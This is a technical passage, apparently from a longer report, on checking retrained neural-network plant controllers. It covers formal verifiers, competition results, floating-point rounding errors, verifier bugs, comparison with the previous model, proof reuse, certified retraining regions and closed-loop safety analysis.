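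The specialised verifier, nnenum, was thousands of times faster than PLCverif on reachability but needed more preparation. The team had to convert the weights from the PLC code into another file format, remove the softmax, which nnenum could not handle, and split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output. Removing the softmax does not change which mode scores highest, but it meant nnenum could not check the softmax itself for overflow. The team also tried VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, without success because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

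PLCverif was slow but could express all six properties, including the one that compares successive PLC cycles. It also checked the code that would run on the PLC. The team recommends using it for as many properties as time allows, switching to a specialised verifier for the rest, and replaying any counterexamples in a simulator.

Exhaustive testing checked all 273,921 input combinations against every property at once in 288 seconds, less time than Z3 needed for any single property in the table. This was feasible because the network has only three inputs and the team had rounded each to a tenth of a degree. At the same speed, adding one input with 131 possible values would raise the time to 10.5 hours, and adding three would raise it to about 20 years. With the original three inputs in steps of a hundredth of a degree, the test would take a little over three days.

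Network size has little effect on exhaustive testing beyond the time per evaluation, but PLCverif and Z3 slow down as the network becomes more complex.

Rounding to tenths is also an assumption. If a sensor reports hundredths, the exhaustive test leaves out most of the readings the network will receive, and it could miss a spike a few hundredths of a degree wide between 23.6 and 23.7. A verifier that treats temperature as continuous would also check the values between tenths.

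### From Reluplex to current tools

The best-known early results come from Reluplex, an SMT solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, to ReLU neurons. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 queries.

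These queries are now a standard test in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the queries originally took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per query. Three of the 13 tools decided all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 queries in under three seconds.

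The same results give a rough idea of what each ingredient contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses good linear bounds but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Agate splits the input ranges but uses plain intervals, and it proved 85. The three leading tools combine splitting with tighter bounds and proved all 139. (Agate was an early version, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished software.)

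The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94 percent) in the competition's main track. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and uses branch and bound. Some of its results show that a network's size is a poor predictor of how difficult a proof will be.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
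| Drone controller, stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| Power-grid optimisation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 68 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

The image classifier is by far the largest network, but its queries concern small changes to given pictures, so many neurons cannot change state. A controller has to respect its limits over the whole input domain, which is a much larger region relative to the range of each input. Even a tiny network can then be hard. On the drone controller, with its 275 parameters, only two tools decided all 80 queries, and the next best decided nine. (That benchmark concerns the drone's behaviour over time, with a model of the drone built into the network.)

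Even when two networks compute the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. One benchmark uses Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more neurons can be either active or inactive, giving the verifier more cases to consider. A retrained candidate might also take much longer to verify than the operational model, even if it has the same layers, so a team that needs a proof before promotion can't rely on the previous run's time when planning its schedule.

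Tools now accept a wider range of properties. Since 2026, the competition's file format has been able to describe properties that apply the same network to two different inputs, such as monotonicity or rate limits. The organisers used this to test 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, and all 50 had counterexamples.

### Whether the proof is about the right thing

A verifier proves only the formula it is given, so if the limit or the input set is wrong, the proof can be valid without establishing the intended property. Random testing has the same weakness, but "proved for every input" sounds more final than "passed 3,000 tests", so readers may be less likely to suspect a mistake in the formula. One simple precaution is to use the verifier to search for an input that meets the formula's preconditions. If none exists, for example because two temperature bounds contradict each other,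 any network would pass.

The proof also covers only the part of the system given to the verifier. A proof about the network alone would not have revealed the preprocessing fault in Zou and colleagues' cement system. If the clamp is included, a proof of the output range reveals nothing about the candidate.

### When rounding breaks a verified result

Most verification algorithms model the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the network that runs on the plant differs slightly from the function in the proof.

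Even the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of deployed networks, gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer that works from left to right and rounds down gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A graphics processor and a PLC may add a neuron's inputs in different orders and so produce slightly different outputs from the same weights.

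The spike network shows how this can affect a limit. In exact arithmetic its maximum is 1.1, so a verifier could prove that the output never exceeds 1.1. A PLC that stores numbers in 32 bits cannot hold 0.7 or 0.7005 exactly. The nearest values it can hold are slightly farther apart, and the slope of 1,200 magnifies the difference. The peak rises to about 1.10003, above the proven limit.

An excess of 0.00003 would rarely harm a valve, but people can search for such errors deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks with architectures and weights that caused an incomplete verifier to produce wrong results. Ordinary retraining would not be expected to produce such a network, so the second result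 matters more where someone could tamper with the candidate.

The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its rules used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another presented an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output satisfies them only within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claim a proof. The organisers concede that their reference computation also rounds, so the verdict in the most borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

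The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If engineers can show that rounding on the PLC changes the valve opening by less than 0.01 percentage points, then proving a minimum of 20.01 percent guarantees at least 20 percent on the PLC. A few comparisons between the PLC and a desktop computer can indicate the size of the rounding error, but they don't guarantee a bound on it.

Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

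The most direct remedy is to verify the deployed code with the PLC's number types, as PLCverif does. Of the four methods in the cooling-tower study, it was the only one that used the same types as the PLC. The exhaustive test tried every input, but it ran in Python with different number types, so the tested network still differed slightly from the deployed one. However, PLCverif took well over an hour, on average, for reachability queries that nnenum completed in less than a second.

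### When the verifier itself is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. A false counterexample does little damage, because engineers discover the error when they run the network on that input. They can't check a false proof this way because it covers every input.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Eight of the 13 tools incurred at least one penalty in the main track. These penalties cover both false proofs and claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner had one penalty, while Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

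A clean record is also limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner claimed 123. No other tool refuted the extra claims, but the people who proposed this benchmark had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

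Two other benchmarks address this problem. One consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles whose answers are known in advance, half with a violation and half without. The other contains counterexamples placed where ordinary gradient searches are unlikely to find them. Engineers can run a similar test on a small scale by adding a narrow spike, like the one in the example, to a copy of the candidate and checking that the verifier reports it.

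Another check that takes little compute is to compare the verifier's intermediate ranges with values from real runs. If a neuron outputs 3.2 on some input but the verifier gave its range as 0 to 3, the verifier has a bug. ACT includes such a check.

Running a second verifier helps if it doesn't share the first one's faults. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same library to compute bounds, so an error there could make both give wrong results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write most of Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, over two months. It decided 3,108 queries without a penalty, but that can't show that its proofs are right in general.

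The strongest safeguard is a proof that a separate program can check. The verifier writes down its splits and, for each final case, the inequalities that rule out a violation. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and that the arithmetic is right, so it can be a much smaller program than the verifier. For the spike network and a limit of 1.2, the complete proof is short enough to check by hand:

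- If x ≤ 0.7005, the second and third neurons are inactive and the first is at most 0.0005. So f(x) ≤ 0.5 + 1200 × 0.0005 = 1.1.
- If x ≥ 0.7005, the first two neurons are active, which gives f(x) = 0.5 + 1200·(0.701 − x + ReLU(x − 0.701)). Here ReLU(x − 0.701) is at most x − 0.7005, so again f(x) ≤ 1.1.

For a large network, the record can contain a great many cases, and storing and checking it takes time. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. A checked proof also doesn't remove the rounding problem if both programs reason about exact numbers. In the example, both lines are correct, but the 32-bit version of the network still peaks at 1.10003. The difference doesn't matter here because the limit is 1.2.

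## Comparing the candidate with the model it replaces

A candidate can be proven to respect its limits and still produce poor outputs within them. Engineers seldom know the right output for every input, but they can use the operational model as a reference because it has a record of running the plant. They can run both networks on any inputs they choose and examine the cases where the outputs differ. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the operator retrained the model to change some outputs.

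### Regressions behind a better average

A regression is an input that the old model handles correctly and the candidate does not. The engineers have to define "correctly" before they compare the two. For the cooling valve, it could mean an opening within the limits and no more than 3 percentage points from the trusted optimiser's choice. They could then look for regressions by running both networks on, say, 1,000 independent inputs from the plant's log.

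| | Candidate correct | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The number of errors falls from 50 to 30, which is unlikely to be luck. On 50 of the inputs, exactly one of the two networks is correct. If both were equally good, these inputs would tend to split evenly between them, and a split of 35 to 15 or better in the candidate's favour would occur about 0.3 percent of the time. Yet half of the candidate's errors are new. Engineers can't see this from the totals, since 950 and 970 correct answers are compatible with any number of regressions from 0 to 30. They therefore need to keep the results for each input and check whether the regressions cluster in one operating mode.

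Sometimes the operational model already breaks a limit at a few inputs, and no candidate is free of violations either. Engineers can then require that the candidate fails only where the old model failed. With f for the old model and g for the candidate,

for all x in X: if f(x) ∈ Y, then g(x) ∈ Y.

If the old model respects the limit everywhere, this is just the ordinary boundary condition for g.

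### The margin argument

The old model can also help to prove a limit. Suppose the valve's raw output must not exceed 100, and engineers have proved two things for every x in the input domain: f(x) is at most 94, and g(x) exceeds f(x) by at most 4. Then

g(x) = f(x) + (g(x) − f(x)) ≤ 94 + 4 = 98.

The candidate stays at least 2 points below the limit, and proving this doesn't require a separate bound on its output. For the minimum of 20, the same argument requires proof that the old model's output never falls below 24 and that the candidate's output is never more than 4 points lower.

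Both proofs must cover the same inputs. If the old proof stops at a water temperature of 25 degrees and the new input domain extends to 28, the argument doesn't cover temperatures above 25. The argument can also fail to prove a limit that the candidate meets. If the old model's maximum is 97 and the largest difference between the models is 4, the argument can't prove a limit below 101, even if the maximum and the largest difference never occur at the same input. Engineers can then split the domain and repeat the argument on each part, or verify the candidate directly.

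Repeated updates use up the margin. If a second candidate differs from the first by up to 4 points, the bound rises to 102 and the argument no longer works. Each new candidate must therefore be compared with the last version that had its own proof.

A difference measured on samples can't replace the proven one. If the largest difference in 3,000 random tests is 3 points, the true maximum is at least that large but may be much larger. Suppose the candidate's output is 9 points higher than the old model's, for example 103 instead of 94, in a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the domain. All 3,000 uniform draws would miss that region 74 percent of the time.

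The sample supports a weaker statement. If the engineers fixed a tolerance of 4 points in advance and the difference stayed within it on every independent test, they can be 95 percent confident that the difference exceeds 4 on at most 0.1 percent of inputs from that distribution. On the remaining inputs, the candidate stays at or below 98.

### Computing the largest difference

Engineers can feed the same input to both networks and subtract the outputs. If both are ReLU networks, the combined calculation is itself a larger ReLU network, so an ordinary verifier can bound the difference. In a mixed-integer program, engineers encode the two networks, f and g, with a shared input x and maximise g(x) − f(x), then f(x) − g(x). Given enough time, the solver finds the exact largest difference and an input where it occurs. *Verification of Neural-Network-Based Explicit Control Systems Using Mixed-Integer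 Programming* (2022) uses this approach to find how far a neural controller can deviate from the original control system. The same calculation can be done with an older network in place of that system.

Bounding the difference between the two networks can take longer than proving the candidate's limit directly, because the combined problem contains the uncertain neurons of both networks, and in the worst case each one doubles the work.

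Differential verification reduces the work by following the difference itself from layer to layer. Take two small valve controllers with a single input x between 0 and 10:

f(x) = 40 + 5·ReLU(x − 2),
g(x) = 40 + 5.2·ReLU(x − 1.9).

Bounded separately, f lies between 40 and 80 and g between 40 and 82.12. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 42.12, because the subtraction ignores that both networks receive the same x. A differential verifier instead notes that the values entering the two neurons always differ by 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neurons' outputs, a for the old model and a′ for the candidate, differ by at most 0.1. Therefore

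g(x) − f(x) = 5·(a′ − a) + 0.2·a′ ≤ 5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 8.1 = 2.12.

This is the exact maximum, which occurs at x = 10. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the step at every layer. It multiplies the old weights by the differences from the previous layer, then adds the weight changes multiplied by the candidate's values.

ReluDiff, a tool that Brandon Paulsen and colleagues published in 2020, compares two networks directly. They reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than verifiers designed for one network. However, they compared networks with copies whose weights they had rounded from 32 to 16 bits, a much smaller change than most retraining makes.

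The method also depends on each neuron having the same role in both networks. Suppose the old network is 40 + 5·ReLU(x − 2) − 3·ReLU(x − 6), and the candidate computes the same function with its two neurons in the opposite order. The true difference is zero, but comparing the neurons by position gives a bound of 64 points in either direction, which is looser than the 52 from simply subtracting the two output ranges. Neurons usually stay in place when training starts from the operational model's weights, but there is no reason to expect them to match when training starts from scratch. A mixed-integer program doesn't require matching neurons because it never pairs them.

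### What an old proof can contribute

If the operational model has a proof, engineers may be able to reuse part of it. FANC (2022), one of two tools from a group around Shubham Ugare that made this practical, stores templates. A template is a set of ranges for the neurons in one middle layer, together with a proof that every combination of values in those ranges leads to an acceptable output. For a changed network, FANC adapts the template and proves it again through the remaining layers. If a new query's ranges at the template's layer then fit inside the template, the proof is complete and FANC doesn't need to follow the query any further. Ugare and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 4.1 times on rounded and pruned networks.

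IVAN (2023) reuses the splits from an earlier branch-and-bound run. On the spike network, a single split on the second neuron proved a limit of 1.2. If retraining raised the factor from 1,200 to 1,210, the same split would still prove that limit, with a bound of 0.5 + 1210 × 0.0005 = 1.105 for both states of the neuron. The verifier has to recompute the bounds for the new weights but doesn't have to search for a good split again. A poor choice of splits can waste time but can't make the proof wrong, because a neuron's two states together cover every input. IVAN's average speed-up was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu networks.

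The conflict records of Elsaleh and colleagues, by contrast, can become false when the weights change. In the spike network, the first neuron switches on at 0.7 and the second at 0.7005, so the verifier can record that the second is never active while the first is inactive. If retraining moved the second neuron's switch-on point to 0.6995, that combination would occur at x = 0.6997. A verifier that reused the old record would skip those inputs and might miss a violation there. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore reuse records only between queries on the same network.

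Newer evidence on templates is less encouraging than the early speed-ups. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) start from a simple model of verification time. In a seven-layer network with a template at the second layer, a query that fits the template saves five sevenths of the usual work. If 80 percent of queries fit, and building and checking templates adds 10 percent, verification takes 1 + 0.1 − 0.8 × 5/7 = 0.53 of the normal time, a speed-up of 1.9. If none fit, it takes 10 percent longer than normal.

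They measured both outcomes on image classifiers, with 750,000 queries per network about changes to a few pixels. They compared their own tool, FastCert, with the earlier practice of putting one template at each of two fixed layers. FastCert first tries 200 sample queries, then chooses the layers and the number of templates. A speed below 1 in the table means that reuse slowed verification.

| Network | Queries that fit, fixed layers | Speed, fixed layers | Queries that fit, FastCert | Speed, FastCert |
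|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained to withstand altered patches | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, trained on worst-case inputs | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed choice across all its tests. Das and colleagues trace the failures to neurons that could be either active or inactive. A template must contain the ranges of every query it covers, so a neuron that is uncertain in any of those queries is also uncertain in the template. If different queries make different neurons uncertain, a template wide enough to cover them all is usually too loose to prove anything.

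These experiments varied the queries and kept each network fixed, so they don't measure reuse after retraining. The gains would probably be smaller for a plant controller, because retraining can shift the ranges in the middle layers out of the old template. Checking a limit over the whole input domain may also take only one query or a few, so the computation spent building templates would benefit few queries.

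### Restricting the retraining in advance

Engineers can also do the proof before retraining, by computing a region of weights in which every network meets the requirement and then keeping the training inside it. Suppose the small valve controller is u = 40 + w·ReLU(x − c), where x is between 0 and 10, and the current weights are w = 5 and c = 2. If w may vary from 4 to 7 and c from 1.5 to 2.5, the largest possible output is 40 + 7 × 8.5 = 99.5, so every network in that region stays below the maximum of 100 for every input. If a training step moves w to 7.6, the training program resets it to 7.

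Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such boxes for real networks by passing ranges of weights, instead of ranges of inputs, through the layers. An optimiser enlarges the box as far as possible while keeping the worst-case accuracy on a set of examples above a threshold. On handwritten digits, training on two tasks in sequence took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

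The guarantee covers average accuracy estimated from a sample, so it must allow for sampling error. For N examples and a permitted chance β that the guarantee fails, the allowance is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), or 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and β = 5 percent. Certifying 90 percent accuracy therefore requires every network in the region to score at least 93.9 percent on the sample. The formula assumes that nobody used those examples to choose the region, so engineers should compute the region on one set and certify it on another.

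*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to networks that choose actions. A rule marks which actions are unsafe in each state of the old task, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. The training program lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, then computes a region of weights in which the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state.

The method checks a state by adding up the probabilities that the network gives to the safe actions. If there are two safe actions and their total is above two thirds, the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above one third and the unsafe actions share less than one third. With M safe actions, the total must be above M/(M + 1). A network that passes the test is always safe, but some safe networks can fail it.

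In one experiment, a network learned to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid and was then retrained on a lake with holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. EWC, a method from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, slows changes to important weights.

| Retraining method | Old lake: risky states with a safe action | Old lake: safe runs | New lake: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
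| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted retraining, the network still chose safely in 88 percent of the risky states, but only one run in ten stayed safe, because a single bad state on the usual path is enough to make a run unsafe. In a second, apple-collecting game, the network chose an unsafe action in 7 percent of the risky states after either unrestricted retraining or EWC. No run reached any of those states, so testing by runs alone would have missed the faults.

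This guarantee covers every listed state and needs no allowance for sampling. However, it applies only when the sets of states and actions are finite and the controller always takes its most probable action. In principle, it could apply to the CERN tower's choice of mode, which has rounded inputs and three options, but not to its continuous fan speed. The guarantee also covers only the hazards of the old task, so any new hazard in the changed plant needs its own check.

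For a continuous input domain, a verifier can pass ranges of weights and inputs through the network together, as in the valve example. The interval arithmetic that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use already allows this. But interval bounds loosen with every layer, and they loosen faster when both the weights and the inputs are uncertain.

### Repairing one fault without undoing a proof

If a candidate has a single known fault, retraining is a blunt way to remove it. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Safe-by-Repair* (2022), warn that repeated retraining can go round in circles, with each round gaining one safety property and losing another. They edit the weights directly instead, which requires a special kind of network that computes

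u = maxⱼ minᵢ ℓᵢ(x),

where each ℓᵢ is a linear function and each minimum runs over a chosen group of them. At almost every state, one linear function determines the output, and its coefficients appear directly among the network's weights.

The repair solves two optimisation problems. The first prevents the unsafe move with the smallest possible change to the function responsible for it. The second adjusts the remaining functions just enough that the repaired one still determines the controller's output at that state. Both limit the size of the coefficients so that the plant, starting anywhere in a protected set of states, can't reach the forbidden zone within a stated number of steps.

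The team tried it on a simulated car that must not cross the line y = 3. They had deliberately falsified 25 of the 1,850 training examples, and from y = 2.999 the car crossed the line two steps later. The repair took about 8 seconds. It changed the steering at that point from a slight turn towards the line to a sharp turn away, and the car did not cross the line in a 50-step simulation.

The car example from Santa Cruz and colleagues is a weak test of whether a repair preserves earlier safety. Their bounds cover only 0.07 seconds (seven steps of 0.01 seconds), in which the car travels about 2 centimetres. Every protected starting point is at least 3.25 metres from the line, so no controller could have broken the guarantee in that time. A convincing test would protect states close to the forbidden zone.

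### When the old model is the wrong standard

Staying close to the old model also preserves its faults. If the old model's valve opening is 12 points too low in a cold start, and the candidate's may differ from it by at most 4 points, the candidate's opening is still at least 8 points too low.

A restriction can also block the change the operator wanted. In one of the digit experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a network trained inside the certified region reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task. They then used some data from that task to decide which weights had to change, and froze 82.5 percent of the weights while computing the region. Accuracy rose to 73 percent, though results varied widely between runs. This remedy requires some data from the new conditions in advance. An operator who retrains because the plant has changed normally has such data.

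Engineers can answer much of the objection by dividing the input domain into a region where the old behaviour should continue and a region where it may change. In the first region, the candidate may differ from the old model by at most, say, 4 points. In the second, it only has to stay within the output limits, and engineers judge its performance against the trusted optimiser. They should set the boundary between the regions before they see the candidate's results, or they may be tempted to move it so that every regression falls where change is allowed.

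The two parts need a transition between them because a ReLU network's output can't jump at the border. Suppose the old model's valve opening is constant there and the candidate's may change by at most 4 points per degree. If the two differ by 4 points at the border and the engineers want a correction of 12 points, the transition must span at least 2 degrees. The tolerance can also apply in only one direction. For a cooling valve, engineers might let the candidate open the valve as far as the output limit allows, but never more than 2 points less than the old model would.

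The input domain can be divided this way only if the inputs distinguish the old conditions from the new. In the gas-separation unit of Rebello and colleagues, feed composition affected the purity but wasn't among the network's inputs. When the feed changed, the correct prediction for the same inputs changed too, so there was no part of the input domain where the candidate could safely be held close to the old model.

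## Behaviour over time: simulation, reachability and shadow operation

The checks so far concern single outputs or pairs of outputs. In service, the controller and plant form a closed loop, where each output changes the plant and so affects the next input. A candidate in this loop can respect every output limit and still drive the plant out of its safe range.

### A cooling loop that leaves its safe range

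Suppose a valve cools equipment that should be at 40°C and must stay between 35 and 45. An opening of 60 percent exactly balances the heat load. For each percentage point above or below that, the temperature falls or rises by a quarter of a degree per minute:

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + 0.25·(60 − uₜ).

For each degree above 40, the old model opens the valve 2 points further and the candidate 5 points:

old model: u = 60 + 2·(T − 40),
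candidate: u = 60 + 5·(T − 40).

The candidate's opening lies between 20 and 100 percent for every temperature from 32 to 48, so a verifier would prove that it stays within its output limits across the whole safe range and beyond. If readings arrive promptly, the candidate also controls temperature better than the old model, reducing a 1-degree deviation to 0.25 degrees in one minute, while the old model reduces it to 0.5 degrees.

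Now suppose each reading arrives one minute late. The equipment starts at a steady 41°C.

| Minute | Old model, late readings | Candidate, prompt readings | Candidate, late readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 40.1 | 40.0 | 37.0 |
| 11 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| 14 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 34.6 |

When readings arrive late, the candidate keeps correcting deviations that have already passed, and each swing is larger than the last. The openings that took the temperature below 35 were all between 44 and 81 percent. With this delay, swings die out only if the controller's slope is below 4 points per degree.

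Such delays occur in practice. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, trained a network to regulate the voltage of a solar inverter in a simulated local power grid. The network ran on an off-campus computer. Its outputs took 4.34 milliseconds to come back, longer than the control period of 3.2 milliseconds, so every action arrived one period late.

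### Simulating whole runs

Closed-loop simulation tests the candidate together with a model of the plant:

1. Draw a starting state.
2. Draw the disturbances, sensor noise and delays for the whole run.
3. Let the candidate choose an action, compute the plant's next state, and repeat until the run ends.
4. Fail the run if the plant leaves its safe range at any moment. Otherwise pass it.

Engineers can run the old and retrained models from the same starting states with the same disturbances, so that any difference in the results comes from the controllers.

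For a confidence bound, the run counts as one test because each step depends on the one before. Three hundred runs of 1,000 steps without a failure give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the chance of a failed run. Treating the 300,000 steps as independent tests would wrongly give a bound of 0.001 percent. A controller can also perform well in most states but badly in most runs, as the network in Anisimov and colleagues' frozen-lake experiment did after unrestricted retraining.

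A run should also be long enough for slow swings to grow and for a cold start to finish. The cooling candidate would pass a ten-minute test, because the temperature stays between 37.0 and 42.5 during those ten minutes.

### Searching for a bad run

Suppose engineers retrain the candidate and its slope falls to 3. The temperature swings now die out even when readings arrive late. The engineers then add a disturbance that pushes the temperature up or down by at most 1 degree each minute. If the disturbances are independent and every size is equally likely, the temperature has a standard deviation of about 1.1 degrees. A deviation of 5 degrees is nearly five standard deviations, so runs with random disturbances will almost never reach it.

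Yet some sequences of disturbances do cause it. If the disturbance cools the equipment by 1 degree a minute for three minutes, warms it for three, and then repeats the cycle, the temperature goes from 40 to 45.2 degrees in 12 minutes. The disturbance is synchronised with the loop's own oscillation and amplifies it. A machine that switches on and off every few minutes could produce such a pattern.

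A directed search can look for these sequences by varying the starting state and the disturbances to reduce a run's margin, which is the plant's smallest distance from the edge of its safe range during the run. The margin is negative if the plant leaves that range. With one disturbance per step, the search must choose 100 numbers for a 100-step run, so engineers often describe the disturbance by a few numbers instead, such as its size and period. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier project that found sequences of image noise that made a neural controller steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

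### When the simulator is wrong

A bad candidate can pass in simulation if the simulator models the plant's response incorrectly. Suppose the cooling simulator uses 0.15 degrees per percentage point instead of 0.25. The candidate with slope 5 then settles in simulation, even with late readings. This error is likely when engineers retrain the controller because the plant has changed, since the simulator may still model the plant as it was before the change.

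Damare and colleagues compared two models of their grid, a set of equations in MATLAB and a more detailed model in an industrial simulator, over 100 runs in each of three configurations. The average difference in voltage was between 0.04 and 0.12 percent, and the largest was 0.21 percent. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of its reference, so tightening the limit in the simpler model to 2.7 percent would more than cover the differences they saw.

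That allowance has two weaknesses. The inverter's conventional controller was running during the comparison, and a neural controller could lead the grid into states where the models differ more. Both models could also be wrong in the same way, which only measurements from a real grid would reveal.

### Two experiments with retrained controllers

*Neural Simplex Architecture* tested networks before and after retraining from the same 1,000 random starting states. One network steered a simulated rover to a target through a field of obstacles. A run counted as a failure if the network proposed an action after which a simpler braking controller could no longer guarantee safety, so the test was stricter than counting only collisions.

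| Result of 1,000 runs | Initial network | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million more updates of the original training only reduced the failures from 100 to 78. Retraining seems to have worked better because it concentrated on states close to where the network had failed. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing. The totals are also not enough to tell whether the 8 failures after retraining were among the original 100 or new.

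The other two results, which look even better, come from networks that the researchers had deliberately under-trained. Failures fell from 1,000 to 0 for a network that controlled insulin doses, and from 976 to 0 for one that balanced a pendulum. These results are about repairing a poor controller, whereas an operational model due for retraining is usually a good one that retraining could make worse. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

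Damare and colleagues completed 100 random runs in each configuration, and their networks never proposed an action that required the conventional controller to take over. They then looked for failures with a gradient search that started from 100,000 states. In the three configurations, the search found 8, 6 and 5 states from which the network alone broke the voltage limit.

The researchers retrained each network from its bad states in turn, while the conventional controller ran the inverter. The amount of retraining depended on how soon the system returned control to the network. With the earliest return, retraining lasted 40 to 56 steps in total, and in every configuration the network still failed from some of the bad states. With later returns, it lasted 70 to 128 steps, and the network no longer failed from any of them. However, these were the states used for retraining, so the result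 doesn't show that the network would no longer fail from nearby states. The study reports no new search for bad states after retraining.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a plan to derive statistical bounds on how much retraining improves safety. The 2022 study, which shares two of its researchers, gives no such bounds. Other recent work tries to replace before-and-after tests with proof, as Anisimov and colleagues did in 2026 for controllers with finitely many states and actions.

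### Following a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis can prove that every run from a set of starting states stays safe, by following the whole set at once:

1. Start with a set of possible plant states.
2. Use a verifier to bound the controller's outputs over that set.
3. Put the states, the output range and the largest disturbances into the plant's equation. The result is a set that contains every possible next state.
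4. Check that this set is safe, then repeat from step 2.

For the cooling candidate with slope 5, prompt readings and a starting temperature between 39 and 41, the openings lie between 55 and 65 percent, so the temperature changes by at most 1.25 degrees in the first step. Widening the starting range by that amount at each end gives a computed set from 37.75 to 42.25. After the second step, the computed set runs from 34.9 to 45.1, which extends beyond the safe range. The actual temperatures converge on 40 and lie between 39.75 and 40.25 after the first step.

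The bounds widen because the calculation combines a temperature of 41 with a valve opening of 55 percent, although the candidate would open the valve to 65 percent at that temperature. Each later step then starts from a set that is too large.

Splitting the starting range into 20 slices of 0.1 degrees greatly reduces the error. Together, the slices lead to temperatures between 39.65 and 40.35. This set lies inside the starting range, so the same argument holds at every later step, and the temperature can never leave the range from 39 to 41. If readings arrived late, the state would also have to include the previous temperature, and 20 slices for each variable would make 400 cells. Every further variable would multiply the number again.

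Katz and colleagues divided the possible states of an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second into cells. Each state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the controller can command, and the plant model then gives the cells the aircraft might enter next. If no chain of cells leads from a starting cell off the runway, that starting cell is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the method can overestimate which cells the aircraft can reach.

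Their controller steers the aircraft using camera images of 8 × 16 pixels, so it has 128 inputs, too many to divide into cells. They therefore trained a second network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's state and two further numbers that represent variations in the scene. They connected this network to the controller and verified the combination, which has only four inputs. They report a guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce. The guarantee does not cover real images that the generator cannot produce, for example one with unusual shadows. The training images all came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator.

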